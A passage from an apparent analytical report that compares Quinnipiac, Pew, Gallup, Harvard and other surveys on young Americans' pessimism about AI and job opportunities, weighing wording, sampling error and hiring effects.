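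UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes a better test, which used forecasts about AI in a wide range of professions. In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults. They told three groups that experts expected AI capable of replacing workers, from software engineers to nurses, to arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a control group no date. Reading any of the forecasts modestly raised worry about job loss, but an earlier date didn't raise it more. Only the 2060 group was significantly more worried than the control group, perhaps because people found the distant date more believable. None of the forecasts changed support for policies such as job retraining or a universal basic income, according to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025).

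The experiment took place two years before Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, when 2026 was still in the future. People may be more willing to believe forecasts with near dates now that AI has advanced so far.

In May and June 2024, Aoki and colleagues surveyed 4,144 full-time employees in the United States and Japan, mostly in office and creative occupations. They told one group that generative AI could replace 14% of current jobs and another that it could replace 47%. (The underlying studies had estimated how many jobs were exposed to automation, not how many would be replaced.) People in both countries revised their estimates for society as a whole. In the United States, those who came to expect more replacement also expected weaker short-term demand for labor in their own line of work, especially if they were highly educated. In this study, the information did affect how people saw their own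 work, perhaps because it concerned jobs like theirs.

Reassurance also works, at least on worry about the wider job market. Arntz and colleagues told some of their respondents about research that found no overall loss of employment from industrial robots. This reduced concern about rising unemployment by 0.15 standard deviations on average, so roughly 56% of the people who received the information were less worried than the average person who did not. The effect had not faded by a follow-up survey.

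These experiments provide some evidence of optimism bias, but none of them distinguishes it from the reasonable possibility that workers know more about their own jobs than a stranger making a forecast does.

### Jobs with little exposure to AI, or jobs that won't last

Many young adults work in restaurants, shops and warehouses, where AI can do or change relatively few of their tasks. In the March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, only 21% of employed Gen Z respondents used AI to help do their job, compared with 37% of employed Millennials and 39% of Gen X. Young workers might therefore see AI as a threat to the careers they hope for rather than to the jobs they have now.

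Exposure to AI does affect fear, but not by much. White-collar workers in the Quinnipiac poll were 10 percentage points more likely than blue-collar workers to be concerned about their own jobs. *What is Work For?* found that 40% of white-collar workers thought AI was at least somewhat likely to replace their job within ten years, compared with 29% of manual and service workers. In the survey by Hartley and colleagues, people in more exposed occupations put their chance of losing their job to AI at 21% on average, and people in less exposed occupations put it at 16%.

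Differences of this size could explain why employed Gen Z respondents were less concerned than Millennials, if that difference is real, but not most of the gap between answers to the two questions. Even among white-collar workers, 71% expected fewer job opportunities, while 32% were concerned about their own job.

People may also worry less about a job they don't intend to keep. A student who waits tables on weekends loses little if the job disappears after graduation. But Quinnipiac did not ask people how long they expected to stay in their jobs, and the result for Baby Boomers is evidence against this explanation. Most will retire within a few years, yet 35% were concerned in 2026, as high a share as in any generation. In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh surveyed a representative sample of American workers and found that those more afraid of losing their job to robots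 or AI were also more likely to intend to switch occupations, although the fear may have prompted those plans.

### Fewer openings without any dismissals

Employers who need fewer people because of AI can start by not replacing some of the people who leave, which is cheaper and less unpleasant than dismissing workers.

Suppose a group of employers has 1,000 jobs. Every year 100 people retire or move on, and the employers hire 100 others. Then AI allows them to cut hiring by a fifth, so they fill 80 openings instead of 100, without dismissing anyone. At the end of the year, all 900 people who wanted to stay are still at work, but new entrants have lost 20 openings. The 20% cut in openings has reduced the total number of jobs by 2%, to 980.

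An employee at one of these firms who says that their own job is safe and that AI has reduced the number of job opportunities is correct on both counts. A graduate who says that AI has reduced opportunities is also correct.

The process can go a long way before anyone loses a job. If a tenth of the staff leave every year and the employers continue to hire 80 people, the number of jobs after t years is:

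jobs = 800 + 200 × 0.9^t

That comes to 918 jobs after five years and 870 after ten, and the total gradually approaches 800, so a fifth of the jobs eventually disappear without a single dismissal. Meanwhile, people who already have jobs also have fewer openings to move to, but the own-job question doesn't cover that loss.

Optimism bias could affect any generation, but a cut in hiring mainly hurts people starting their careers. Reduced hiring could therefore explain why Gen Z in particular is so pessimistic about the job market but not unusually worried about its current jobs. Some research suggests that hiring of young workers has slowed in the occupations most exposed to AI, though the cause is disputed.

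*Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (Merritt, Dominski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,995 managers in the United States and Britain watched two-minute videos in November 2025. Those who watched a video about AI displacing labor lowered their staffing plans by 0.2 standard deviations, compared with those who watched a neutral video about AI companies. The drop was larger among managers who had been planning to hire. Managers who saw the displacement video also lowered their intention to adopt AI, by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, so they were not planning to replace people with software. They seem to have become more cautious in general. If managers behave this way outside the experiment, talk of job losses could reduce hiring by itself.

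Another experiment found no such effect. Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025), in *Beliefs about Bots*, told German tax advisers how far AI could automate the occupations in their firms. The advisers had underestimated the potential for automation and raised their estimates, but did not change their short-term hiring plans. Both experiments measured intentions and did not track what the firms later did.

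If the damage comes through hiring, the question about people's own jobs missed those most affected, because Quinnipiac did not ask it of students without jobs or anyone looking for work. The question about job opportunities was the closest the interviewers came to asking them about their own future. Including them could change the result considerably. Suppose two-thirds of Gen Z adults are employed. The 26% of them who were concerned would then make up 17% of all Gen Z adults. If half of the remaining third were also concerned about their prospects, the share would be 34%, and if all of them were, it would be 51%.

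## How much Gen Z uses AI, and whether use goes with pessimism

In the March 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 16% of Gen Z said they had never used AI tools, compared with 27% of all adults. Interviewers listed eight activities and asked people whether they had used AI for any of them.

| Have used AI for | Gen Z (%) | Millennials (%) | Gen X (%) | Baby Boomers (%) | Silent Generation (%) | All adults (%) |
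| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Researching topics of interest | 63 | 52 | 57 | 41 | 18 | 51 |
| School or work projects | 42 | 35 | 27 | 10 | 1 | 27 |
| Writing something | 35 | 33 | 35 | 16 | 7 | 28 |
| Analyzing data | 35 | 34 | 30 | 14 | 3 | 27 |
| Creating images | 32 | 33 | 25 | 9 | 2 | 24 |
| Personal advice | 24 | 20 | 12 | 6 | 2 | 15 |
| Medical advice | 23 | 22 | 26 | 15 | 8 | 20 |
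| Companionship | 8 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Never used AI | 16 | 21 | 22 | 39 | 54 | 27 |

Gen Z led in using AI for research, for school or work projects, and for personal advice. It was about level with Millennials and Gen X on writing and data analysis, but only with Millennials on images. Its leads over Millennials are not very secure. With the sample sizes assumed earlier (220 and 330), the 11-point lead on research is about two standard errors, and the 7-point lead on projects could easily be due to chance. The clearest break in the table is between Gen X and Baby Boomers, around age 60.

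The March 2026 poll didn't ask how often people used AI, but the April 2025 Quinnipiac University Poll did. In that poll, 26% of Gen Z used AI tools very often, compared with 19% of Millennials and 16% of Gen X. The shares who used them either very often or sometimes were nearly the same, at 48%, 46% and 49% respectively.

Gen Z's use of AI for particular tasks seems to have grown a lot since then. The share that had used it for research rose from 42% to 63%, and the share that had used it for data analysis rose from 19% to 35%. Some of that growth may come from a change in the questionnaire. In 2025 interviewers skipped the list of activities for anyone who had just said they never used AI, and 9% of Gen Z gave no answer. In 2026 they read the list to everyone, and only 1% gave no answer.

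Gen Z also rated its own knowledge of AI highest. In 2026, 64% felt they knew a great deal or a good amount about it, compared with 52% of Millennials, 47% of Gen X and 29% of Baby Boomers. Quinnipiac didn't test anyone's knowledge, so these figures partly measure confidence.

### Why so few young workers use AI in their jobs

The generations rank differently on AI use at work. Employed members of Gen Z used AI for their jobs much less than Millennials did (21% against 37%), and also less than Baby Boomers (28%). If Quinnipiac reached about 140 employed members of Gen Z and 250 employed Millennials, the gap between those two groups is nearly three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

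The gap may be new. In April 2025, 27% of Gen Z workers told Quinnipiac that they used AI tools in their work very often or sometimes, compared with 32% of Millennials and 27% of Gen X. The two years aren't strictly comparable, because the 2025 question offered four answers and the 2026 one only yes or no, but the 2025 figures don't show young workers far behind.

Type of job probably explains only part of Gen Z's 21% rate of AI use at work. In 2026, 49% of white-collar workers and 18% of blue-collar workers used AI for their job. If young workers used AI at the same rates as other people in their type of job, a 21% rate would mean that only about one in ten Gen Z workers were white-collar and the rest blue-collar. The true white-collar share is surely higher. However, the white-collar category includes both junior and senior office jobs, which differ greatly. AI use at work varies more by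 household income than by job type, from 11% in households earning under $50,000 to 62% in those earning over $200,000.

Seramount, a workplace research firm, surveyed more than 1,800 white-collar Americans and found that 58% of Gen Z used AI in their current role, compared with 63% of Millennials and 67% of Gen X (Lin, 2026, *Only 18% of Gen Z workers want to build AI skills*). The 5-point gap between Gen Z and Millennials is smaller than the 16-point gap Quinnipiac found, which suggests that much of Quinnipiac's gap comes from the jobs young people hold.

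Seniority probably explains some of the rest. According to Axios' *Here's who's leading AI adoption in the workplace* (2026), Gallup found in February that 67% of leaders in organizations offering AI tools used AI at least a few times a week, compared with 46% of employees who managed nobody. Few people under 30 are leaders. Lin also describes young workers' fear that colleagues will think less of them for using AI, which might make some of them reluctant to tell a survey interviewer that they use it.

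Many employed members of Gen Z are students with part-time jobs, and they may do most of their AI-assisted work for class. If two-thirds of Gen Z adults have jobs, the 21% of those workers who use AI at work make up 14% of all Gen Z adults, but 42% of Gen Z had used AI for school or work projects. Some of the difference will come from past jobs, but most of it is probably coursework. These students may have seen AI write a passable essay but not what it does in an office.

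Use at work has kept growing since the poll. In February 2026, Gallup surveyed 23,717 employees and found that 50% used AI in their role at least a few times a year, 28% at least a few times a week and 13% daily (Kemp, *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*). By August those shares were 53%, 32% and 16%, according to Gallup's tracking page. Quinnipiac's March figure for all workers, 32%, is much closer to Gallup's weekly figure than to its yearly one, so people who use AI only occasionally probably told Quinnipiac's interviewers they didn't use it for their job.

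Gallup's tracking page has no breakdown by age, so it can't show whether young workers have caught up, but it does show that AI use varies widely by industry. In August, 44% of employees in technology used AI daily, as did 29% in finance and 24% in professional services. No other industry was above 17%. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users spend less time writing and searching for information since they started using AI, while most notice no change in collaboration or mental effort. Junior office staff do a lot of both tasks, which might give a young person some reason to expect fewer openings.

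### Are people who know AI better less optimistic about jobs?

In the March 2026 release, Triantoro linked young people's familiarity with AI to their pessimism about the labor market. "AI fluency and optimism here are moving in opposite directions," she said.

Across the five generations, self-rated knowledge of AI and the share expecting fewer job opportunities both fall steadily from Gen Z to the Silent Generation. But many other things also change with age, including how many working years people have left. If fluency with AI itself made people pessimistic, we would expect the same pattern when the sample is divided in other ways.

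| Group, March 2026 | Know a great deal or a good amount about AI (%) | Never used AI (%) | Expect fewer job opportunities (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gen Z | 64 | 16 | 81 |
| Millennials | 52 | 21 | 71 |
| Gen X | 47 | 22 | 67 |
| Baby Boomers | 29 | 39 | 66 |
| Silent Generation | 11 | 54 | 57 |
| Household income under $50,000 | 42 | 38 | 72 |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | 44 | 24 | 76 |
| $100,000 to $200,000 | 46 | 21 | 71 |
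| Over $200,000 | 61 | 7 | 63 |
| Men | 49 | 26 | 65 |
| Women | 41 | 28 | 74 |
| Four-year college degree | 55 | 16 | 73 |
| No four-year degree | 39 | 33 | 68 |

People in the richest households rate their knowledge of AI nearly as highly as Gen Z does, and a smaller share of them have never used it, yet they are among the least pessimistic groups. Men rate their knowledge higher than women do and are less pessimistic. College graduates fit Triantoro's description, although the 5-point difference in their pessimism could be due to chance. Because the relationship between fluency and optimism depends on how the population is divided, age probably explains much of the pattern across generations.

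The changes over time don't fit well either. In April 2025, 67% of Gen Z felt they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI. A year later that share was no higher, while the share expecting fewer job opportunities had risen by 20 points.

The tables also can't show whether the people who use AI most are the ones who expect fewer jobs, because Quinnipiac didn't split the job-opportunities question by use or knowledge in either year. The ecological fallacy is the assumption that a pattern between groups also holds between the people in them. Suppose a pollster interviews 100 young adults, of whom 80 use AI, and 100 older adults, of whom 40 do. The table gives two invented sets of answers.

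| Group | People | Expect fewer jobs, case A | Expect fewer jobs, case B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Young users | 80 | 60 (75%) | 68 (85%) |
| Young non-users | 20 | 20 (100%) | 12 (60%) |
| All young adults | 100 | 80 (80%) | 80 (80%) |
| Older users | 40 | 20 (50%) | 32 (80%) |
| Older non-users | 60 | 45 (75%) | 33 (55%) |
| All older adults | 100 | 65 (65%) | 65 (65%) |

In both cases, young adults use AI more than older adults and are more pessimistic. But among people of the same age, users are 25 points less pessimistic than non-users in case A and 25 points more pessimistic in case B. If a pollster published only the overall figures for young and older adults, readers could not tell these cases apart.

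Quinnipiac's figures don't include the share of Gen Z AI users who expected fewer job opportunities, but they imply it was at least about 77%. Since 81% of Gen Z expected fewer opportunities and only 16% had never used AI, at least 65% must have both used AI and expected fewer opportunities. So trying AI hasn't made most young adults in the sample optimistic about jobs. The few who have never used it could be either more or less pessimistic than those who have.

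### Knowledge goes with both excitement and strong concern

On some other questions, Quinnipiac did publish answers by how much people felt they knew about AI. Among those who said they knew a great deal, 50% were very concerned about AI and 44% were excited about it, compared with 31% and 12% of those who said they knew hardly anything. People who know little about AI seem to have weaker feelings about it, both positive and negative.

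In these answers, the relationship between knowledge and concern among individuals is the reverse of the one across generations, so comparing generations alone would give the wrong direction for the effect of knowledge. If members of Gen Z were as concerned as other people with the same level of knowledge, about 40% of them would be very concerned, but the actual figure was 35%. For Baby Boomers, the same calculation gives 35%, but the actual figure was 39%. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

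In April 2025, 74% of people who used AI very often expected it to do more good than harm in their daily lives, compared with 50% of those who used it sometimes, 28% of those who used it rarely and 20% of those who never did. This doesn't mean that using AI made people more positive, because those who expect little good from it have less reason to use it.

The 2026 poll doesn't break down answers by AI use, but its breakdown by knowledge suggests that this optimism has faded. Among people who felt they knew a great deal about AI, the share expecting more harm than good in daily life rose from 31% to 54% in a year. Among those who knew hardly anything, it rose from 51% to 61%. The samples are too small to establish that pessimism grew faster among the knowledgeable.

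### The Gallup survey of people aged 14 to 29

Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (April 2026) provides the best evidence on how young people's use of AI relates to their feelings about it. Gallup ran the study with the Walton Family Foundation, a charity that funds education projects, and GSV Ventures, which invests in education technology. They surveyed 1,572 people aged 14 to 29 online between February 24 and March 4, shortly before Quinnipiac's interviews.

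Gallup drew the respondents from its panel, whose members it recruits at random by address and telephone. The panel includes only adults, so Gallup reached 695 of the teenagers through their parents. The margin of error is 3.6 points for the full sample, which makes this a much more precise survey of young people than Quinnipiac's. But its youngest respondents were still at school, while Quinnipiac's Gen Z group begins at 18.

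About half of these young people used AI at least weekly, including 22% who used it daily. Another 11% used it monthly and 20% every few months, while 19% never did. Gallup found essentially the same frequencies in 2025. Among schoolchildren, 56% used AI at least weekly, compared with 48% of young adults.

Their feelings about AI changed much more than their use of it. The share who said AI made them excited fell from 36% to 22%, and the share who felt hopeful fell from 27% to 18%. Anger rose from 22% to 31%, while anxiety, at 42%, was about the same as in 2025. The earlier survey, Gallup's *How American Youth View AI*, included nearly 3,500 people aged 13 to 28, so the two surveys cover almost the same birth years, a year apart. Being a year older may explain a little of the change, but hardly a 14-point fall in excitement. More frequent use can't explain it either, because use barely changed.

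Young people who used AI often felt much better about it than those who never did.

| AI makes me feel | Daily users (%) | Never use AI (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Curious | 69 | 28 |
| Excited | 44 | 4 |
| Hopeful | 38 | 2 |
| Anxious | 28 | 60 |
| Angry | 18 | 59 |

Within Gen Z, people who use AI more feel more positive about it, the reverse of what Triantoro's comparison between generations might suggest. The table doesn't show that daily use makes people feel better about AI, since dislike of AI may keep people from using it. Daily users' excitement also fell by 18 points over the year and their hopefulness by 11, while their anger and anxiety stayed about the same.

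None of these emotions is specifically about work. Gallup researcher Zach Hrynowski thinks worse prospects for entry-level workers may be behind the rising anger, and points out that the oldest members of Gen Z are the angriest (Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype*, 2026). That would fit, since they are the most likely to be looking for their first serious job. But the emotion questions didn't cover reasons, so Hrynowski's explanation is a guess.

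Gallup did ask employed respondents to weigh the risks of AI in the workforce against the benefits. In 2026, 48% thought the risks were greater, up from 37% in 2025, while 15% thought the benefits were greater, down from 20%. The remaining 37% in 2026 saw the two as about equal. The question didn't specify the risks. Job losses are an obvious possibility, but someone worried about mistakes in AI-written reports could give the same answer. Many evidently worry about quality, because 69% of these workers would have more trust in work done without AI, while 28% would have more trust in work a person did with AI's help.

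### Frequent users at work are more afraid for their own jobs

Among workers of all ages, those who use AI often are more likely to fear losing their jobs. In *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, Makridis analyzed four rounds of Gallup surveys from 2023 to early 2026. In most rounds, employees who used AI at least several times a week were more than twice as likely as occasional users to think it very likely that technology would eliminate their job within five years. Overall, roughly 3% to 4% were that worried in most rounds. The gap between frequent and occasional users was widest in 2024, at 6.7 percentage points.

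Makridis concludes that using AI raises anxiety about losing one's job. Comparing frequent and occasional users is not strong enough evidence for that, because the two groups are different people in different jobs. A translator probably uses AI more than a nurse and has more reason to fear it, whether or not using it changes how either of them feels. Makridis found that workers in occupations more exposed to AI were more afraid. AI users are also more likely to already have good jobs (Jones, 2026, *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed*), so they may have more to lose.

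Employers' decisions matter too. In the February survey, 18% of all employees thought their job was likely to disappear within five years because of AI or automation, compared with 23% of those whose employer had adopted AI (SAN's *Half of Americans are using AI at work*). An employee whose company has just bought an AI system might use it more and worry more about the company's plans for it. How managers treat people also seems to matter. Makridis found that the link between frequent use and fear was 6.8 points smaller among workers who felt most respected than among others, and this held when Gallup followed the same workers over time.

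The results for workers and for young people in general are compatible, because someone can enjoy using AI and also notice that it does much of their job. In the survey by Hartley and colleagues, AI users were also less likely than non-users to see almost no risk to their jobs.

Gen Z's low use of AI at work might therefore help explain why so few of its workers fear for their own jobs, but the effect is probably small. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 7% of employed Gen Z respondents were very concerned about their job becoming obsolete, compared with 15% of employed Millennials. Gen Z was also 16 points less likely to use AI at work. Even with the widest gap that Makridis found, 6.7 points, that difference in use would account for only about 1 point of the 8-point difference in concern.

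## What other surveys of young people find

Quinnipiac's 81% comes from telephone interviews with roughly 200 members of Gen Z over five days. Other pollsters have asked larger samples of young Americans different questions about AI and work, and their figures are mostly lower.

The closest match is a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults, conducted from June 22 to 28, 2026. Respondents belong to a standing panel, and most answered online, while some spoke to an interviewer by phone. *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (Pew Research Center, 2026) gives the exact questions, and *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) breaks the answers down by age.

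Harvard's Institute of Politics (IOP) surveys about 2,000 Americans aged 18 to 29 every spring and fall, using an online panel run by the polling company Ipsos. Because everyone in the sample is young, the margin of error is under 3 points, compared with 6 to 8 for Quinnipiac's 81%. Harvard IOP's *Survey of Young Americans’ Attitudes toward Politics and Public Service* (2025) lists several questions on AI and work from the fall 2025 edition. The Harvard Crimson's *Democratic Youth Vote Dominates Midterm Predictions, Harvard Poll Finds* (2026) covers the fall 2026 edition.

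Marist, another university pollster, surveyed 1,542 adults online in July 2025 for *AI Use, September 2025* (Marist Poll, 2025). A year later, the news site Axios and Generation Lab, a firm that polls young people, surveyed 1,075 adults aged 18 to 34. Talev (2026) reported the results in *Youth poll*.

The table starts with questions about jobs in general and ends with questions about the respondents' own lives.

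| Survey | Date | Young people asked | Mode | Question | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quinnipiac | March 2026 | Gen Z, among 1,397 adults | Telephone | Will AI decrease or increase job opportunities for people, or make little difference? | 81% decrease |
| Pew Research Center | June 2026 | Ages 18–29, among 3,488 adults | Mostly online | Will AI lead to more or fewer US jobs over 20 years, or make little difference? ("Not sure" offered) | 73% fewer |
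| Marist Poll | July 2025 | Gen Z, among 1,542 adults | Online | Will AI create more jobs than it eliminates, or the reverse? | 70% eliminate more |
| Harvard, in The Harvard Crimson | Sept.–Oct. 2026 | 2,024 people aged 18–29 | Online | Is AI replacing jobs a serious threat to your long-term financial security? | 64% serious |
| Harvard IOP | Nov. 2025 | 2,040 people aged 18–29 | Online | How much of a threat is AI to your job prospects? | 59% a threat, 26% a major one |
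| Harvard IOP | Nov. 2025 | The same 2,040 people | Online | Will AI create more opportunities for you or take more away? | 44% take away, 14% create |
| Axios and Generation Lab, in Talev | July–Aug. 2026 | 1,075 people aged 18–34 | Not stated | Have you or someone you know lost a job to AI? | 27% yes |

### Pew's June 2026 survey

Pew asked whether AI would lead to more jobs, fewer jobs or not much difference in the United States over the next 20 years. Among all adults, 71% said fewer, up from 64% in August 2024, while 5% said more, 10% said not much difference and 14% weren't sure.

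The next table sets Pew's results by age beside those of the nearest generation in the Quinnipiac poll.

| Age in Pew's survey | Fewer jobs, 2024 (%) | Fewer jobs, 2026 (%) | Change (points) | Nearest Quinnipiac group, March 2026 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | 61 | 73 | +12 | Gen Z, 81 |
| 30–49 | 66 | 74 | +8 | Millennials, 71 |
| 50–64 | 69 | 72 | +3 | Gen X, 67 |
| 65 and over | 58 | 63 | +5 | Baby Boomers, 66 |
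| All adults | 64 | 71 | +7 | All adults, 70 |

Pew's and Quinnipiac's national figures are almost the same. But Pew's figure for adults under 30 matched its figure for people aged 30 to 64, while Quinnipiac's figure for Gen Z was 10 points higher than for Millennials and 14 points higher than for Gen X.

The two pollsters agree better about the direction of change. In Pew's surveys, the under-30s went from being less pessimistic than the middle-aged to being equally pessimistic. In Quinnipiac's, Gen Z went from being as pessimistic as Millennials to being more pessimistic. If Pew reached about 500 people under 30 each time, with a design effect of 1.5, the 12-point rise in pessimism in that group is more than three standard errors. Pessimism rose by about 6 points among people 30 and over, and the 6-point difference between the two rises is only about one and a half standard errors. Pew's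 evidence that young people's views changed faster is therefore suggestive, like Quinnipiac's.

Pew also asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The question doesn't mention jobs.

| Year | Ages 18–29, more concerned (%) | 30–49 (%) | 50–64 (%) | 65 and over (%) | Ages 18–29, more excited (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
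| 2021 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 | 25 |
| 2022 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 | 19 |
| 2023 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 | 17 |
| 2024 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 | 19 |
| 2025 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 | 14 |
| 2026 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 | 11 |

Concern jumped in every age group between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT became popular. After that it levelled off among people aged 30 to 49 and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64, but it kept rising among the under-30s, and by 2026 most of them were more concerned than excited. Pew described AI differently in 2021, as computer programs that learn tasks humans typically do. That probably made little difference, since the results barely moved when Pew changed the wording in 2022.

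The 55% for young adults is close to the 52% for all adults, which fits Quinnipiac's finding that Gen Z was not unusually concerned about AI in general. An earlier Pew survey, from February 2026, fits that finding less well. In Pew Research Center's *Younger adults are more wary of AI’s potential impact on society* (2026), 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative impact on society over 20 years, compared with 39% of those aged 30 to 49 and 37% of those aged 50 and over. The shares expecting a negative impact on themselves were 37%, 30% and 28%.

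In Pew's surveys, young adults are more pessimistic than other adults about AI's effect on society, but their expectations for jobs are similar. In Quinnipiac's March poll, they were unusually pessimistic about jobs and close to other adults on whether AI will do harm in daily life. This difference is a reason to be careful with any theory of why Gen Z is pessimistic about jobs in particular.

### Why Pew and Quinnipiac disagree about the young

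Pew's respondents aged 18 to 29 were born between mid-1996 and mid-2008, almost the same years as Quinnipiac's Gen Z, so the definition of "young" does not explain the difference between the two polls. Timing is also unlikely to explain it, because young people's pessimism would have had to fall between March and June, against the trend in both series.

Unlike Quinnipiac, Pew offered "not sure" as an answer. People who would otherwise say that AI will make little difference seem to choose that option when it is available. In Quinnipiac's poll, 23% of adults either said AI would make little difference or had no opinion, while in Pew's, 24% either said it would make little difference or weren't sure. The share expecting fewer jobs was practically the same in both polls.

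The "not sure" option could still hide greater pessimism among young adults if they chose it much more often than other people. If 14% of Pew's respondents aged 30 to 49 were unsure, the same as the national figure, then 74 of every 86 with an opinion, or 86%, expected fewer jobs. For that share to be 10 points higher among young adults with an opinion, 24% of all young adults would have to be unsure. That would leave only 3% to say either "more jobs" or "not much difference", whereas 16% of Gen Z gave one of those two answers to Quinnipiac. The "not sure" option might account for a few points of the disagreement, but not all of it.

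Pew asked about the next 20 years, which may have raised its figures for older people. Quinnipiac set no period, so a 60-year-old may have thought about the next few years and a 22-year-old about a whole career. Pew's figures for the two middle age groups are 3 and 5 points higher than Quinnipiac's for Millennials and Gen X. But this doesn't explain why Pew's figure for young people is 8 points lower than Quinnipiac's, unless many of them expect jobs to disappear soon and come back later.

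Another difference in wording is that Quinnipiac asked about "job opportunities" and Pew about "jobs". Openings can fall well before total employment does, and young people are more likely to be looking for work, so they could reasonably give a more pessimistic answer to Quinnipiac's question. This seems the most plausible of the wording explanations. A pollster could test it by giving each version to a random half of the same sample.

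Talking to a live interviewer can change answers too, and the young adults who agree to a long call from an unknown number may be unusual. But Quinnipiac also used live telephone interviews in April 2025, when Gen Z and Millennials were both at 61%, so phone interviewing alone doesn't produce a gap between them.

That leaves chance. Earlier, Gen Z's lead over all older adults in the Quinnipiac poll came out at 14 points, with a standard error of 3.8. Pew's equivalent is about 3 points, nearly all of it due to the low figure for people over 65. With the sample size and design effect assumed above, its standard error is about 2.6. The two leads differ by 11 points, and the standard error of that difference is:

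√(3.8² + 2.6²) = 4.6 points

The 11-point difference is about 2.4 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a difference this large roughly 2% of the time. If the wording accounts for 4 of those points, the remaining 7 are only 1.5 standard errors, which chance could easily explain. The most likely explanation is a mixture of wording and chance.

If both polls had measured the same thing, the average of their two leads, weighted toward the more precise one, would be about 7 points, with a 95% range of 2 to 11. Gen Z is probably somewhat more pessimistic about jobs than older adults taken together, but by less than the Quinnipiac poll suggests. It is unclear whether Gen Z is more pessimistic than people in their thirties and forties.

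### What young people expect for themselves

In a fall 2025 Harvard poll, 26% of young people called AI a major threat to their job prospects and 33% called it a minor one, while 23% saw no threat and 16% didn't know. More saw a threat in AI (59%) than in outsourcing (48%) or immigration (31%).

Harvard's 26% happens to match the share of employed Gen Z who told Quinnipiac they were concerned about their job becoming obsolete, but the questions differ. Harvard asked everyone, including people without jobs, about their prospects, which cover jobs they hope to get. Its 59% total is therefore a better guide to how young people see their own future than Quinnipiac's 26%, though more than half of that total answered "minor".

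Harvard also asked whether AI would create more opportunities "for you" or take more away. 44% said it would take them away, 14% said it would create them, 17% expected no change and 23% didn't know. The 44% is far below Quinnipiac's 81%, partly because so many of Harvard's respondents chose "don't know". Excluding those answers and the few refusals raises Harvard's figure to 59% and Quinnipiac's to 84%, which cuts the gap from 37 points to 25.

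Timing probably explains some of the remaining gap. Harvard's interviews took place in November 2025, between Quinnipiac's two polls. If Gen Z's pessimism rose steadily from 61% to 81%, it would have been about 73% by then. That leaves less than 20 points to be explained by the change from "people" to "you" and by Harvard asking about opportunities of any kind.

Pew's February survey allows a cleaner comparison because Pew asked the same people the same question about society and about themselves. Young adults were 11 points less likely to expect a negative impact on themselves than on society. The difference was 9 points for the two older groups, so young adults are much like older adults in this respect.

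In Harvard IOP's *Harvard Youth Poll* (2025), 49% of graduates expected AI to take away opportunities for them, compared with 45% of college students and 42% of those with no degree who weren't in college. Among young women the figure was 48%, and among young men 40%. The party gap was wider, with 52% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expecting to lose opportunities. The national divide over AI and jobs evidently exists among people under 30 too.

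The same poll found that 41% of young people expected AI to make work less meaningful, while 14% expected it to make work more meaningful. Some of their pessimism about AI and work is evidently about what jobs will be like.

### Where AI ranks among young people's worries

Harvard IOP's next poll, *Survey of Young Americans’ Attitudes toward Politics and Public Service* (2026), ran from March 26 to April 3, starting three days after Quinnipiac finished interviewing. It contains no questions about AI. In an open-ended question about which national issue concerned them most, 1% of young people named jobs or unemployment. Half said rising prices put them personally at a lot of risk.

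Yet 70% of the 342 respondents at four-year colleges thought it would be difficult for their classmates to find a permanent job after graduating, while 25% thought it would be easy. The margin of error on the 70% figure is about 6 points. Harvard asked them to judge by "the current state of the economy", so a student could be pessimistic without thinking of AI.

In fall 2026 Harvard returned to AI, with a list of possible threats to young people's long-term financial security. Peck and Talev (2026), in *Young Americans are losing faith in the future*, give the top three:

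- rising prices and the cost of living, 79%
- the power of large corporations, 68%
- trade wars, 68%

The Harvard Crimson reports that 64% of respondents saw AI replacing jobs as a serious threat. It lists three threats that ranked higher, prices by a wide margin and the other two narrowly, so AI was fourth at best. The 64% doesn't show a rise from the 59% of a year earlier, because the newer question was about financial security and the earlier one was about job prospects.

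A poll of registered voters by Yale students overlapped with Quinnipiac's interviews in March 2026. Respondents saw pairs of issues and chose which mattered more to their vote. Yale Youth Poll's *What young voters think about Trump, ICE, Israel, and AI* (2026) reports that voters of all ages picked the cost of living 84% of the time it appeared and AI 24% of the time. The top worries about AI itself were misinformation and a loss of independent thinking, among both voters overall and the 2,008 respondents aged 18 to 34. The younger voters put less emphasis on AI displacing blue-collar workers than voters overall did. Yale's published margins of error are 1.4 points for everyone and 2.0 for the young, smaller than even a simple random sample would give (1.7 and 2.2), so its results are less precise than they look.

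Young people are also pessimistic about things other than AI. In Harvard's fall 2026 poll, 27% expected to be worse off financially than their parents and 25% expected to be better off. Five years earlier, those figures were 17% and 39%. In an interview for *Disillusion runs deep among young Americans* (Boles, 2026), Harvard's polling director, John Della Volpe, attributed young people's unhappiness with the country's direction to economic worry and a feeling of being ignored in politics. He didn't mention AI. Someone who expects everything to get worse will probably expect AI to make things worse too, and none of these polls can separate general pessimism from pessimism about AI in particular.

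### Has AI already cost them jobs?

In the Axios and Generation Lab poll, 27% of people aged 18 to 34 believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job because an employer replaced them with AI. This includes 3% who believed it had happened to them, about 32 people in the sample, and 24% who believed it had happened to someone else they knew. Another 61% said they knew nobody who had lost a job this way.

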